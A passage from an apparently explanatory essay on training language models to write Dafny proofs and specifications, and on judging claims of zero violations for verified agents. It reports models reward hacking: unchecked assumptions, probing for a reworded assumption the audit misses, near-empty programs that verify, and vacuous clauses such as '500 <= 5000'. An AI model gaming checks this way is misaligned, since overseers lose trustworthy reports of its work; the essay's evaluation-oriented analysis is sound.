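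The proof check is more fragile than the specification check, which compares against a correct version and so catches even changes that nobody anticipated. The proof check looks for constructs on a forbidden list, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as strong as that list. If a list banned `assume false` but no other assumptions, for example, `assume 1 == 2` would pass and have the same effect.

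In one of their logged episodes, the task's contract was impossible to satisfy, and the model used an unchecked assumption to get around it. Dafny reported success, but the audit rejected the program. In the next turn, the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check, though it reached its length limit before submitting one. The environment reports which construct caused a rejection and lets the model run the audit before submitting. This helps the model undo an accidental change, but it also makes it easier to search for a construct missing from the audit's list.

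The penalties apply only to the submitted program, not to the reasoning that led to it. Ma and colleagues cite Baker and others (2025), who found that penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it.

### When the bonus is withheld

Ma and colleagues' printed formula for the score of a submission is

$$s=\Omega-1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{audit failed}]-3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{proof check failed}]+2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{verified and proof intact}]$$

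where Ω is the obligation ratio from the previous section. The penalty of 1 is for a changed specification or altered code.

The formula leaves it unclear whether a program with a changed specification can earn the bonus. If "proof intact" means only that the program passed the proof check, then a program that verifies against a weakened specification scores Ω − 1 + 2, which is between 1 and 2 and more than any legitimate partial proof can earn. The paper's text instead gives a range of −1 to 0 for such a program. According to the appendix, this is because a submission that fails either half of the audit is scored as if the verifier had rejected it. This matches the logs, where one submission that verified with a changed specification had a ratio of 0.4 and scored 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, rather than the 1.4 it would have scored with the bonus.

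The next table shows how this difference would affect GRPO advantages during training. In a group of four episodes, three end in genuine partial proofs scoring 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, and the fourth ends in a false pass.

| Treatment of the false pass | Its score | Advantages of the honest attempts | Advantage of the false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed specification, bonus paid | 1.4 | −1.12, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.62 |
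| Changed specification, bonus withheld | −0.6 | +0.12, +0.77, +0.77 | −1.67 |
| Both checks failed, bonus withheld | −3.0 | +0.43, +0.65, +0.65 | −1.73 |

Somebody who implemented the formula with the bonus paid would train the model to change specifications and discourage the honest attempts.

With the bonus withheld, the possible outcomes rank as follows.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, and passed both checks | 2 to 3 |
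| Honest attempt that doesn't verify | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification or altered code | −1 to 0 |
| No submission in the whole episode | −1.5 |
| Failed the proof check only | −3 to −2 |
| Failed both checks | −4 to −3 |

Submitting nothing is penalized because most early submissions earn close to zero. Without the penalty, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty steps. With these scores, submitting nothing ranks above dishonest submissions that fail the proof check but below those that change the specification, although the appendix says that −1.5 ranks it above any dishonest submission. The discrepancy probably matters little, because an honest attempt never scores below 0, even if it doesn't compile.

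The larger penalty for a failed proof check doesn't push the model away from assumptions three times as hard, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. In the example, lowering the false pass's score from −0.6 to −3 moves its advantage only from −1.67 to −1.73. The gap in advantage between the weakest honest attempt and the other two shrinks more, from 0.65 to 0.22. A very large penalty therefore makes it harder for the model to learn which partial proofs are better.

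Ma and colleagues had a related problem when they trained with a second network that predicts the reward, as PPO does. The training reward rose while the share of held-out problems verified fell. They attribute this to the network learning to predict the penalties, which are easy to detect from a program's surface features, and neglecting the obligation ratio.

### A false pass in the middle of an episode

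In another logged episode, the model had to annotate a method that removes the odd numbers from an array. It made four submissions.

| Submission | Dafny's result | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the `for` loop as a `while` loop | Failed | Rejected | 0.0 |
| Restores the loop, but leaves a postcondition unproved | Failed | Accepted | 0.6 |
| Contains essentially no program | Verified | Rejected | −0.6 |
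| Restores the program and adds the missing invariant | Verified | Accepted | 3.0 |

The nearly empty file passed verification because it contained nothing that Dafny could fail to prove. If the reward had depended only on Dafny's result, the file would have received full reward.

The false pass did not lower the model's reward here because only the best submission counts. This was a test episode, but in training the tokens of the empty program would have received the same advantage as those of the real proof. The penalty affects training only when the episode contains no better submission. A model can therefore correct a mistake without losing reward, but the reward also does little to discourage a false pass before a real proof.

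### How often the audit rejected submissions

At the start of training on DafnyBench, the audit rejected between 10% and 45% of submissions, depending on model size. The rate fell in every run, and with the 35B model it came close to zero. On SWE-Proof code generation it ended at 0.4%. In the later experiments where the model also had to repair the repository, no submission failed the proof check.

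The starting rates are shares of all submissions, including those that failed verification, and they count careless changes such as the rewritten loop above, so they are not hack rates. They do show that untrained models often edit parts of a file that the task requires them to leave alone.

The fall in the rates is good evidence that the models stopped making the changes the audit detects. It can't show that they stopped producing false passes altogether, because the rates don't include those the audit misses. To estimate how many it misses, somebody would have to inspect a sample of the accepted programs. It is also unknown how common false passes would have become without the audit, because the pass-or-fail run that Ma and colleagues used for comparison also rewarded only sound proofs.

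### Real proofs of poor specifications

An audit can't detect the problem when a program has a real proof but the original specification was too weak. In the exercise from Tan's first experiment where the contract required only a non-negative result, the model returned 0. It changed no clause, assumed nothing and altered no given code, so the answer counts as a strict success, and Ma and colleagues' reward would give it the full bonus. The same problem arises when a model writes the weak specification itself and a later step treats it as fixed.

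Tan notes that his checks catch modified contracts and commands that switch off verification, but cannot detect every specification that is too weak or reveals the answer. He later filtered the tasks using a language model's ratings, which are not proofs, so some poor specifications may have remained.

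## Judging a claim of zero violations

An integrity audit checks whether a single program passed with a real proof. Papers usually report a total, such as zero violations across a benchmark. Banerjee and colleagues claim zero violations on all four of their tasks. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know whether the zero was measured or proved, what counts as a violation, which cases the claim covers, and what any proof assumes.

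### Measured and proved zeros

Banerjee and colleagues ran the finished agents on held-out cases and found no violations. They also proved that the agents cannot break the specification on any valid input, whatever the model's weights.

The count alone supports a much weaker claim. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent test cases contain no violations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

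$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Benchmark | Test cases | Violations | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline | 38 | 0 | 7.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 47 | 0 | 6.2% |
| Customer service, retail | 97 | 0 | 3.0% |
| HumanEvalDafny | 99 | 0 | 3.0% |
| DafnyBench | About 700 | 0 | 0.4% |

An airline that relied on the count alone could not rule out a violation rate as high as one in 14 conversations. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need 2,995 conversations without a violation.

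The test sizes in the table are inferred, because the paper gives only the total and the number of training cases. For customer service, subtracting the training cases and the two examples shown to the planner leaves 97 retail and 38 airline conversations. The final pass rates fit these sizes, since 53.6% is 52 of 97 and 52.6% is 20 of 38. However, one airline violation rate, 25.5%, matches no whole number out of 38. For HumanEvalDafny, the subtraction gives 102, but every reported percentage matches a whole number out of 99. These discrepancies are too small to change the limits much.

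The counts are large enough to show that enforcing the policy helps. An agent that Banerjee and colleagues built without the policy broke it in 10.3% of retail conversations. At that rate, only about one in 38,000 tests of 97 conversations would contain no violations.

However, Banerjee and colleagues measured violations against the same specification that the guard enforces, so the test was not independent of the guard. If the policy checker wrongly approves a refund, the guard lets the refund through, and an evaluation with that checker counts it as compliant. The measured zero is therefore weak evidence that the checker is right. An independent test would need a second checker, or people who compare a sample of the tool calls with the company's written policy.

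The proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, including inputs from customers who try to get round the policy, whereas a measured violation rate applies only to cases like those in the test. With the proof, a violation can occur only if something in the trusted base, meaning everything the proof relies on, is wrong.

Measuring violations is still useful alongside the proof, because Banerjee and colleagues proved properties of Dafny programs but ran Python translations of them. A gross error in the translation, or in the code that connects the agent to its tools, would probably have caused violations in the tests.

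### What counts as a violation

A contract may permit outputs that accomplish nothing. An agent that always used its fallback, returning every Dafny program unchanged or handing every customer to a human, would have no violations. A violation rate therefore means little without the task results.

| Agent, all using Qwen3-8B | Retail: resolved | Retail: violations | Airline: resolved | Airline: violations |
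|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Built without the policy | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| Built with the policy | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

Banerjee and colleagues' best agent never broke the policy, but it failed to resolve 45 of the 97 retail requests and 18 of the 38 airline requests. Agent-C, an agent designed by hand around the same policy checker, had already reached zero violations on this benchmark. There is moderate evidence that the newer agent has a higher success rate. It resolved 72 of the 135 requests across both domains and Agent-C resolved 56, a gap that would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the two sets of results were independent.

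They also conclude that constraints steer the search towards better agents. But the agent built with the policy resolved only four more retail requests and three more airline requests than the one built without it, which could easily be luck. Their comparison with Agent-C running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, calls for the same caution, because the difference between 52.6% and 47.3% is two airline conversations.

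Whether violations are counted per call or per conversation also matters. The guard checks each tool call, taking the earlier calls into account, while the table gives the share of conversations with a violation. If an agent makes ten calls per conversation and each has a 1% chance of breaking the policy, 9.6% of conversations contain a violation. Reporting only the rate per call would make this agent look almost ten times safer.

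Two axioms guarantee a large part of compliance in advance. They state that every reply other than a tool call is compliant, and so is every transfer to a human. An agent could therefore promise a customer a refund that the policy forbids, and the conversation would still count as free of violations as long as the agent never called the refund tool.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss their combined effect. The printed agent's prompt tells the model to handle changes to basic-economy tickets by cancelling the reservation and booking again. Each call may satisfy its own rule, but together they effectively change the ticket. This may break the policy, depending on what the airline wanted to prevent, but the checker can test only the written rules.

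Finally, a reader should compare the contract in a paper's text with the contract in its code. In the text, the annotation agent's output must parse and match the input program apart from annotations. The agent's printed postcondition includes only the second requirement. The comparison tool presumably rejects programs that don't parse, but this is not among the printed axioms, so a proof of the postcondition does not establish that the output parses.

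### Which cases the claim covers

For the formula task, Banerjee and colleagues found a verified program for 33 of the 35 problems. They don't report what happened to the other two, but their algorithm returns no program when a search fails, so it probably produced no formula for them. The next table compares this result with those of PySR and of LLM-SR, a method in which a language model proposes formulas. The table uses the results at the lower noise level.

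| Method | Formula met the bounds | Formula broke the bounds | No verified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 13 | 22 | Does not verify |
| LLM-SR | 24 | 11 | Does not verify |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 33 | 0 | 2 |

The comparison still favours the verified programs, especially since the other two methods only had to meet the bounds on test data. But the accurate summary is that the 33 programs returned had no violations, and that no program was returned for two problems.

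The accuracy comparison with LLM-SR, like the one with PySR, leaves out the problems where the other method's formula broke the bounds. Banerjee and colleagues' average normalised error was 0.020, compared with 0.158 for LLM-SR, at the lower noise level, and almost the same at the higher one. That average covers at most 24 of the 35 problems. It doesn't measure how well the verified programs fitted the data on the 11 problems where LLM-SR broke the bounds, and where the constraint made the most difference.

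The precondition also excludes some cases. The proof for the example formula applies only when x ≥ 0, and the proof for the annotation agent, as stated in the text, applies only when the input program parses. Dafny checks preconditions only for callers within the verified program. When the input comes from a user or another system, somebody has to add a check before the agent runs. Otherwise the agent may run on an invalid input, which the guarantee doesn't cover, without anyone noticing.

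### The trusted base

The soundness theorem in *SEVerA* is conditional. If φ stands for all the axioms together, the theorem has the form

$$\varphi\ \Rightarrow\ \forall x:\ \Phi(x)\Rightarrow\Psi\big(x,f(x)\big)$$

The guarantee is everything to the right of the first arrow, and it holds only if the axioms are true. Banerjee and colleagues state that they assume the library functions meet their contracts and always finish, and that verifying those functions is outside the scope of their work. They also assume that Dafny's translation to Python is correct for the part of the language they use. These are only some of the assumptions behind the guarantee.

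| What the guarantee relies on | Example of a failure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms about library functions | An axiom is false for negative numbers | Test it on many values, or prove it in a proof assistant |
| Contracts of library functions | The function returns a value that its contract excludes | Run the function and evaluate the contract |
| Checkers supplied by the user | The policy checker approves a forbidden refund | Compare its decisions with those of people or a second checker |
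| Dafny, Boogie and Z3 | The verifier accepts a false statement | Repeat the proof with another version or another solver |
| Translation to Python | The Python code behaves differently from the Dafny code | Run the same inputs through a second translation |
| Code around the agent | A tool call reaches the company's system without passing the guard | Log every call at the point where it takes effect |

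Some of these failures are easy to overlook because the assumption is true in mathematics. The contract for `sqrt` guarantees that the result r satisfies r · r = x exactly. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't guarantee this. For example, squaring the computed square root of 2 in Python gives 2.0000000000000004. If the translated program uses floating-point numbers, as neural networks do, a formula that barely meets its bound in exact arithmetic could miss it by a rounding error. The tuned example avoids this problem because its coefficient of 1.11 keeps it 11% above the bound for x ≥ 1.

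A subtler assumption is that identical guarded model calls return the same value. The paper writes these calls as Dafny functions, and a Dafny function must always return the same value for the same arguments. But Banerjee and colleagues tune a separate network for each call. Suppose a program sets a and b with two identical calls, each of which returns a number between 0 and 1, and then computes a − b. From the printed notation, Dafny could prove that the answer is 0. When the program runs, however, the first network might return 0.2 and the second 0.9, making the answer −0.7.

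The published formula example doesn't rely on such an equality, since its two calls have different arguments and its proof uses only their bounds. The actual implementation may also avoid the problem, for instance by declaring the calls as methods, because a Dafny proof can use only a method's postcondition to establish facts about its result. A reader would need to check the code to confirm this.

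Time limits belong on the list as well. The customer service settings limit each Z3 query to 10 seconds, with up to two retries. The guarantee holds only if a check that times out counts as a rejection, because otherwise a slow query could let a forbidden call through.

### False and contradictory axioms

One axiom about powers, as the main text of *SEVerA* prints it, is false. For all real x, d₁ and d₂ it states

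$$x\le 1\ \wedge\ d_1\ge d_2\ \Rightarrow\ x^{d_1}\le x^{d_2}$$

In words, the claim is that raising a number no greater than 1 to a larger power never makes it bigger. With exponents 2 and 1, this holds for x = 0.5, since 0.25 ≤ 0.5, but fails for x = −2, since 4 is greater than −2.

The appendix has a corrected version that applies only when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The contract for `pow` also requires x ≥ 0, so a verified program can't compute a power of −2. The main text's version is therefore probably a simplification for readers, and it doesn't undermine the example.

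An axiom can be false without being contradictory. Dafny has no built-in facts about `pow` and uses only what the axioms and the contract state. With the loose axiom, its proofs would be correct for some hypothetical function that satisfies the axiom, but the conclusions might not hold for actual powers. Adding two facts that are true for every real x, x¹ = x and x² = x · x, makes the axioms contradictory, because Dafny can then derive that 4 ≤ −2.

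Once the assumptions contradict each other, the verifier can prove anything. A counterexample has to satisfy all the assumptions, and no values can, so Z3 correctly reports that there is no counterexample, whatever the obligation is. In the theorem above, φ is then false, so the implication is true but doesn't guarantee its conclusion.

The appendix contains a contradiction of this kind, though it may be a misprint. One clause in the printed contract for `exp` is that x ≥ 0 implies x ≥ 1. Anyone who calls `exp(0.5)` may therefore assume that 0.5 ≥ 1. With that clause in the library, Dafny should accept the following agent for the formula task:

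```dafny
method Agent(x: real) returns (y: real)
  requires x >= 0.0
  ensures x <= 1.0 ==> y >= pow(x, 0.8)
  ensures x >= 1.0 ==> y >= sqrt(x)
{
  var unused := exp(0.5);
  y := -7.0;
}
```

The agent returns −7 for every input, which is always out of bounds. Its code contains no `assume` statement and does not change the specification. Someone who audited only the submitted program would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the library supplied with the task.

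Other printed clauses are false, though not outright contradictions. Under the contract for `pow`, the result is at most 1 whenever x ≤ 1 and the exponent is at most 0, but 0.5 to the power −1 is 2. The contract for multiples of π uses 3.141592653589793 as an upper bound on π, which is slightly too low. The lists may also be incomplete. In the maths task, the fallback returns `0`, so Dafny must be able to prove that `0` fits the grammar, but the only printed axiom about a particular expression concerns an empty pair of answer markers.

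A reader has to inspect the axioms actually used, because Dafny can report a program as verified even if they are false. The reported agents may still satisfy their specifications. The code that Banerjee and colleagues ran may contain the correct clauses, and the formula example depends only on true facts about powers.

Two tests catch many such errors with little effort. One has Dafny try to prove `false` from the axioms and a few calls to each library function. A successful proof means the assumptions are contradictory, but they may be contradictory even if the attempt fails, since Z3 can miss proofs. The other runs every library function on thousands of random inputs and evaluates each clause of its contract. The clause for `exp` would fail on the first input between 0 and 1.

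### Bugs in verifiers and compilers

Even with true axioms, the verifier itself can be wrong. Researchers look for such errors by *fuzzing*, which means running a tool on many automatically generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes several such efforts, including work on Dafny's verifier and compiler. Fuzzing exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, which analyses C programs, and these were then fixed. It also exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on when they approve a chip design, and the vendors have since fixed them.

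A compiler bug can be as harmful as a soundness bug in the verifier, because the program that runs can be wrong even when the proof about its source code is sound. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that neither code review nor verification will catch such a bug, since both examine the source. In *SEVerA*, such a bug would arise in the translation from Dafny to Python.

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, the layer between Dafny and Z3, by comparing its verdicts on generated programs with what those programs do when run. Boogie accepted no incorrect programs, which is somewhat reassuring. It rejected about 20% of the correct ones (65,347 of 331,151), often because they lacked annotations.

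That second result is also a measured zero, so it needs the same scrutiny. Z3 has had soundness bugs, but triggering them takes specially constructed formulas, which the test's random generator was unlikely to produce. The result is good evidence about simple programs but weaker evidence about complicated ones.

It is even weaker for programs found by a long search. Banerjee and colleagues' planner gets at most ten attempts to write a program that verifies, whereas a training run like Tan's calls Dafny many thousands of times and rewards whatever passes. A soundness bug that ordinary programmers almost never meet could therefore spread through a model's output like any other false pass.

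A claim of zero violations should name the exact versions of the verifier, solver and compiler, so that a user can look up later bug reports and rerun the proofs on a repaired version. Public records make this possible for some tools. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists faults found in VerCors, another program verifier, with their numbers in the project's issue tracker. For each fault that the developers have fixed, the tracker also records the version that contains the fix. How fast a project repairs soundness bugs matters more than how many it has found, since a project that nobody tests will have found few.

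### Why a stated trusted base is still an advantage

A sceptic could say that the proof only changes what the user has to trust. Instead of a language model, the user has to trust axioms, checkers, a solver and a compiler, and some of the printed axioms are wrong.

These assumptions are written down, so people can examine them one by one. The formula task lists ten mathematical functions with contracts and six further axioms. A careful reader can go through them in an afternoon and can find the error in `exp` by testing a single value. Correcting it requires changing one line and rerunning the proofs, and the correction then applies to every input.

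The usual alternative is a learned judge, a language model that reads each output and decides whether it complies. Its assumptions are spread over billions of weights, so nobody can list them or correct one in isolation. Evaluators can only measure how often it errs. By the formula from the start of this discussion, showing with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly approves fewer than 0.1% of violations requires it to classify about 3,000 known violations without a mistake. Evaluators must repeat the test when the judge or the kind of input changes.

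The advantage has limits. Z3 and Dafny's compiler are large programs that no ordinary user will read, though many other people use them, so their bugs are more likely to be found. The axioms, library contracts and checkers written for a single project are short, but often only the project's own team has examined them, so an inspection should start with them. Some requirements, such as whether a reply is polite, also have no exact definition to write a checker for. A learned judge may be the only option for these, and it gives a measured rate rather than a proof.

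### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any claim of zero violations, whether or not it involves Dafny.

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody prove the zero or count it? | A theorem with its conditions, or a count with the number of cases | "Zero violations" with neither |
| If it is a count, what rate could it have missed? | An upper limit from 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 0.0% from a few dozen cases |
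| Who decided what was a violation in the test? | A checker or reviewer independent of the guard | The guard's own checker |
| What exactly does the contract require? | The formal contract, identical in the text and the code | A description in words only |
| What is the unit? | A rate per call and a rate per complete task | A rate per call for a task with many calls |
| How useful are the compliant outputs? | Task success and fallback rate next to the violation rate | A violation rate alone |
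| Which cases are missing? | The number of failed searches, timeouts and invalid inputs | Averages over the successful cases |
| What does the proof assume? | A full list of axioms, library contracts and checkers | "Verified" with no list |
| Has anyone tested the assumptions? | Random tests of each contract and a failed attempt to prove `false` | Axioms that a model wrote and nobody reviewed |
| Which program did they prove correct, and which one runs? | The same program, or a tested translation with version numbers | A proof about source code and no tests of the deployed system |

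## Finding what the specification leaves out

A program can pass the integrity audit and rest on true axioms but still be useless because its specification doesn't describe what the author wanted. A specification is *incomplete* if it allows an output that the author would reject.

### A maximum function with a gap

Suppose somebody wants the largest element of an array and writes a single postcondition: no element is larger than the result.

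```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  for k := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
  }
  m := m + 1000000;
}
```

This program meets its contract because `m` is at least as large as every element after the loop, and adding a million doesn't change that. For the array [3, 7, 5], the method returns 1,000,007. Returning a constant would not work, because Dafny's integers have no upper limit. A method that always returned 1,000,000 would fail on an array containing 1,000,001. But with 32-bit integers, the method could skip the loop and always return 2,147,483,647.

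The author forgot to require that the result be one of the elements:

```dafny
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
```

Together, the two postconditions allow only one answer. If two numbers satisfied both, each would be an element at least as large as the other, so they would be equal.

But now no program can meet the contract, because an empty array has no element for the result to equal. Dafny will reject even an implementation that works for every non-empty array until the author adds `requires a.Length > 0`, which makes the caller responsible for avoiding empty arrays. A method that reported "no maximum" for an empty array would be just as reasonable, and only the author can choose between the two.

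The contract still puts no limit on running time. A method that compares every element with every other one returns the right answer, but on a million elements it makes about 10¹² comparisons, where a single pass needs about 10⁶. Dafny proves only that the method finishes. The author could add a step counter as a second result, with a postcondition that limits it. The proof would then limit only the counter's value, so somebody would have to check that the code increments it at every step.

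Dafny handles most side effects better. A method may change existing arrays and objects only if its contract lists them in a `modifies` clause, so `Max`, which has no such clause, can't alter `a`. If the author added `modifies a`, the method could fill the array with zeros and return 0. Both postconditions would hold, because `a[i]` in a postcondition means the element's value when the method returns, and the starting value is written `old(a[i])`. Even without `modifies a`, the method may print the array, because Dafny doesn't track printing unless the user turns that check on. This matters if the contents are confidential.

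### Four kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clause | Nothing requires the result to be an element | A bad output that satisfies the specification |
| Clause with the wrong meaning | The author writes "implies" instead of "and" | A bad output that satisfies it, or a good one that doesn't |
| False assumption about the environment | Another thread changes the array during the loop | Tests of the whole running system |
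| Requirement with no agreed formal definition | The user wants the best job offer, not the highest salary | People comparing the results with what they wanted |

A clause with the wrong meaning can be harder to notice than a missing one, because the author thinks the specification already covers the point. Suppose the membership clause in `Max` were `exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] == m`. When i = −1, the left side of the implication is false, which makes the implication true, so every value of `m` satisfies the clause. Dafny warns about this pattern because it is usually a mistake.

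A clause can also exclude too much. Yan and colleagues show a contract that their model wrote for a method that divides 100 by x. The precondition rightly requires x to be non-zero, but it also requires x to divide 100 exactly, which the division doesn't need. The method verifies, but no verified program can call it with x = 3.

Even when the contract is exactly what the author wanted, a verified program can return a wrong result if an assumption about its environment is false. Dafny's proof for `Max` assumes that nothing else changes the array while the loop runs. If another thread changes it, the result may be neither an element of the array nor a maximum. The false axioms from the previous section cause a similar problem, except that they are part of the proof's written input.

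When a requirement has no agreed definition, such as the "best" job offer, whoever writes the specification has to choose a formal substitute. A program that provably returns the offer with the highest salary may still pick a job that nobody wants. Adding clauses about location or working hours, for example, may improve the substitute, but no proof can show that it matches what the user means by "best", because that meaning has no formal definition.

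### Training a model to write specifications

A model that writes the specification is more likely to leave clauses out if it is rewarded whenever the result verifies. Yan and colleagues trained models to add a contract and proof annotations to existing code, and at first rewarded any output that compiled and verified. The models learned to omit clauses that were hard to prove and to write ones that were always true. One contract included the postcondition `500 <= 5000`, and another had a clause that ended in `|| true`.

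Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and let P′ and Q′ be the model's. Dafny must prove two implications:

$$P\Rightarrow P'\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\Rightarrow(Q'\Rightarrow Q)$$

The precondition check, P ⇒ P′, ensures that the model's contract covers every input that the reference covers. The postcondition check ensures that, on those inputs, any output satisfying the model's postcondition also satisfies the reference's.

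Here the reference is the finished contract for `Max`. A specification with only the upper-bound clause passes the precondition check because it has no precondition that could exclude an input. It fails the postcondition check because, on [3, 7, 5], the result 1,000,007 satisfies its postcondition but not the reference's. A specification that adds `requires a.Length > 100` fails the precondition check. The code must also verify against the model's specification. Otherwise a model could pass the postcondition check by writing `ensures false`, which implies every other postcondition.

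The table gives results on 512 held-out programs for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | Verification and strength rewards | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
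| 14B | Verification and strength rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When trained with the verification reward alone, the 0.5B model produced as many verified programs as the 14B model, which suggests that the verification rate no longer measured skill. For the 14B model, that reward raised the share of verified programs by 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Adding the strength reward lowered the share of verified programs by 7 points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18.

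Performance was much lower on 300 harder programs that chain several functions together. The 14B model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference for 14 of these programs (4.7%) before reinforcement learning and 23 (7.7%) after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method needs a reference because we can prove that one specification is stronger than another, but not that either is strong enough. The code can't serve as that reference, because a program's strongest true specification describes exactly what the program does, including its bugs. A model given only the code therefore can't determine which behaviour the author intended.

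In these experiments Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, mostly for code translated from Python, and people only spot-checked the proofs. When a reference is weak, a weak specification earns the full reward. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a reference is a limitation, but point out that a model can write a stronger specification than the reference, because the checks set only a minimum.

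Readers can easily misjudge a specification's strength, as shown by an example that Yan and colleagues call strictly stronger than its reference. The method searches a grid for a princess and returns her row and column. The reference requires the grid to contain a princess and guarantees that the returned cell holds her. The trained model's contract also covers grids without one. It guarantees that there is no princess if the result is (−1, −1), and that the returned cell holds her if neither coordinate is −1. As printed, neither clause applies when only one coordinate is −1, so the contract permits the result (−1, 3) on any grid. The reference excludes that result, so the contract should have failed the postcondition check.

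The printed contract may be missing a clause, or the check may have been too lenient. The paper's appendix describes inserting the comparison into the original code, where Dafny may be able to use the code itself in the proof. If the code alone is enough to prove Q, then Q′ ⇒ Q is provable even when Q′ is just `true`. A designer can avoid this by putting the comparison in a separate lemma that treats the result as an arbitrary value.

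### Verified programs that failed in use

In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues required the agent to write a patch to the real repository as well as the Python program and its proof. For each of 109 held-out issues, they checked the program with Nagini and the patch with the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. In the run with the proof specialist, the best verification rate was 88.1% and the best rate of passing the tests was 72.5%.

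At the checkpoint with the most proofs, 96 programs verified, and no more than 79 patches passed at any checkpoint. So at least 17 of those 96 verified programs, or 18%, came with a patch that failed. The true number could be higher, because the two figures may come from different checkpoints.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, states a guarantee that helps explain these failures. If a program verifies and the patch is equivalent to it, the patch passes the hidden tests. The guarantee assumes this equivalence, which the proof doesn't establish. If the rest of the guarantee holds, each of the 17 patches behaved differently from the program the agent had proved correct.

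During training, the verification rate rose from 76.1% and the patch success rate from 59.6%. These increases don't show that writing a proof helps an agent fix the repository. The comparison run removed the proof specialist but still required a proof, so it can't separate the effect of proving from that of practice at writing patches.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of a missing clause. Its agent, also called AxDafny, writes Dafny programs and revises them using the verifier's errors. The researchers gave it programming-contest problems with formal specifications and up to 20 attempts at each. They then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the contest's own tests on them, with its time limits.

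| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 38 of the 127 verified programs passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer, but programs stopped at the time limit had not answered every test. The specifications did not limit time or memory, so the agent could choose a slow method that was easier to prove. Breen and colleagues also blame the Python that Dafny generates, which handles sets and maps slowly. They don't report how many failures each cause produced, so the 89 failures can't all be counted as evidence of slow algorithms.

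*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three systems that coordinate several computers. Experts had verified IronFleet by hand in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar by hand in Coq. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or sent wrong results to clients.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs had apparently kept bugs out of the protocols, and most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test those assumptions. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

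### Testing a specification

An author can test a specification before anyone writes a program for it. In Dafny, the easiest way is to write the postcondition as a *predicate*, a function that returns true or false, and try it on specific values. The version below uses a sequence `s` in place of the array.

```dafny
predicate IsMax(s: seq<int>, m: int) {
  (forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= m) &&
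  (exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i] == m)
}

lemma TestIsMax() {
  var s := [3, 7, 5];
  assert s[1] == 7;
  assert !IsMax(s, 1000007);
  assert !IsMax(s, 5);
  assert IsMax(s, 7);
}
```

The line `assert s[1] == 7` is a hint that points the solver to the element it needs. The next two lines test bad outputs, which the specification must reject, and the last line tests a good one. Without the membership clause, `assert !IsMax(s, 1000007)` would fail, showing that the specification is incomplete.

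Bad outputs are most useful when they are nearly right, but people tend to think of obviously wrong ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes its bad outputs from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors write inputs to break each other's solutions. When an input breaks a solution, that solution's wrong answer becomes an output the specification should reject. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses wrong answers from language models that attempted the problems.

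Testing a specification on correct outputs reveals clauses that exclude too much. Sensible first tests include boundary cases, such as an array with one element, with duplicates, or with only negative numbers. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the input must be a sorted array, but a specification that requires each element to be larger than the one before it wrongly rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].

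If Dafny can't prove one of these assertions, the specification may be wrong or the solver may have missed a proof. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked with Verus, handled undecided cases by compiling the specification into ordinary code and running it on the test values. Dafny can also run `IsMax`, because the predicate checks only finitely many positions.

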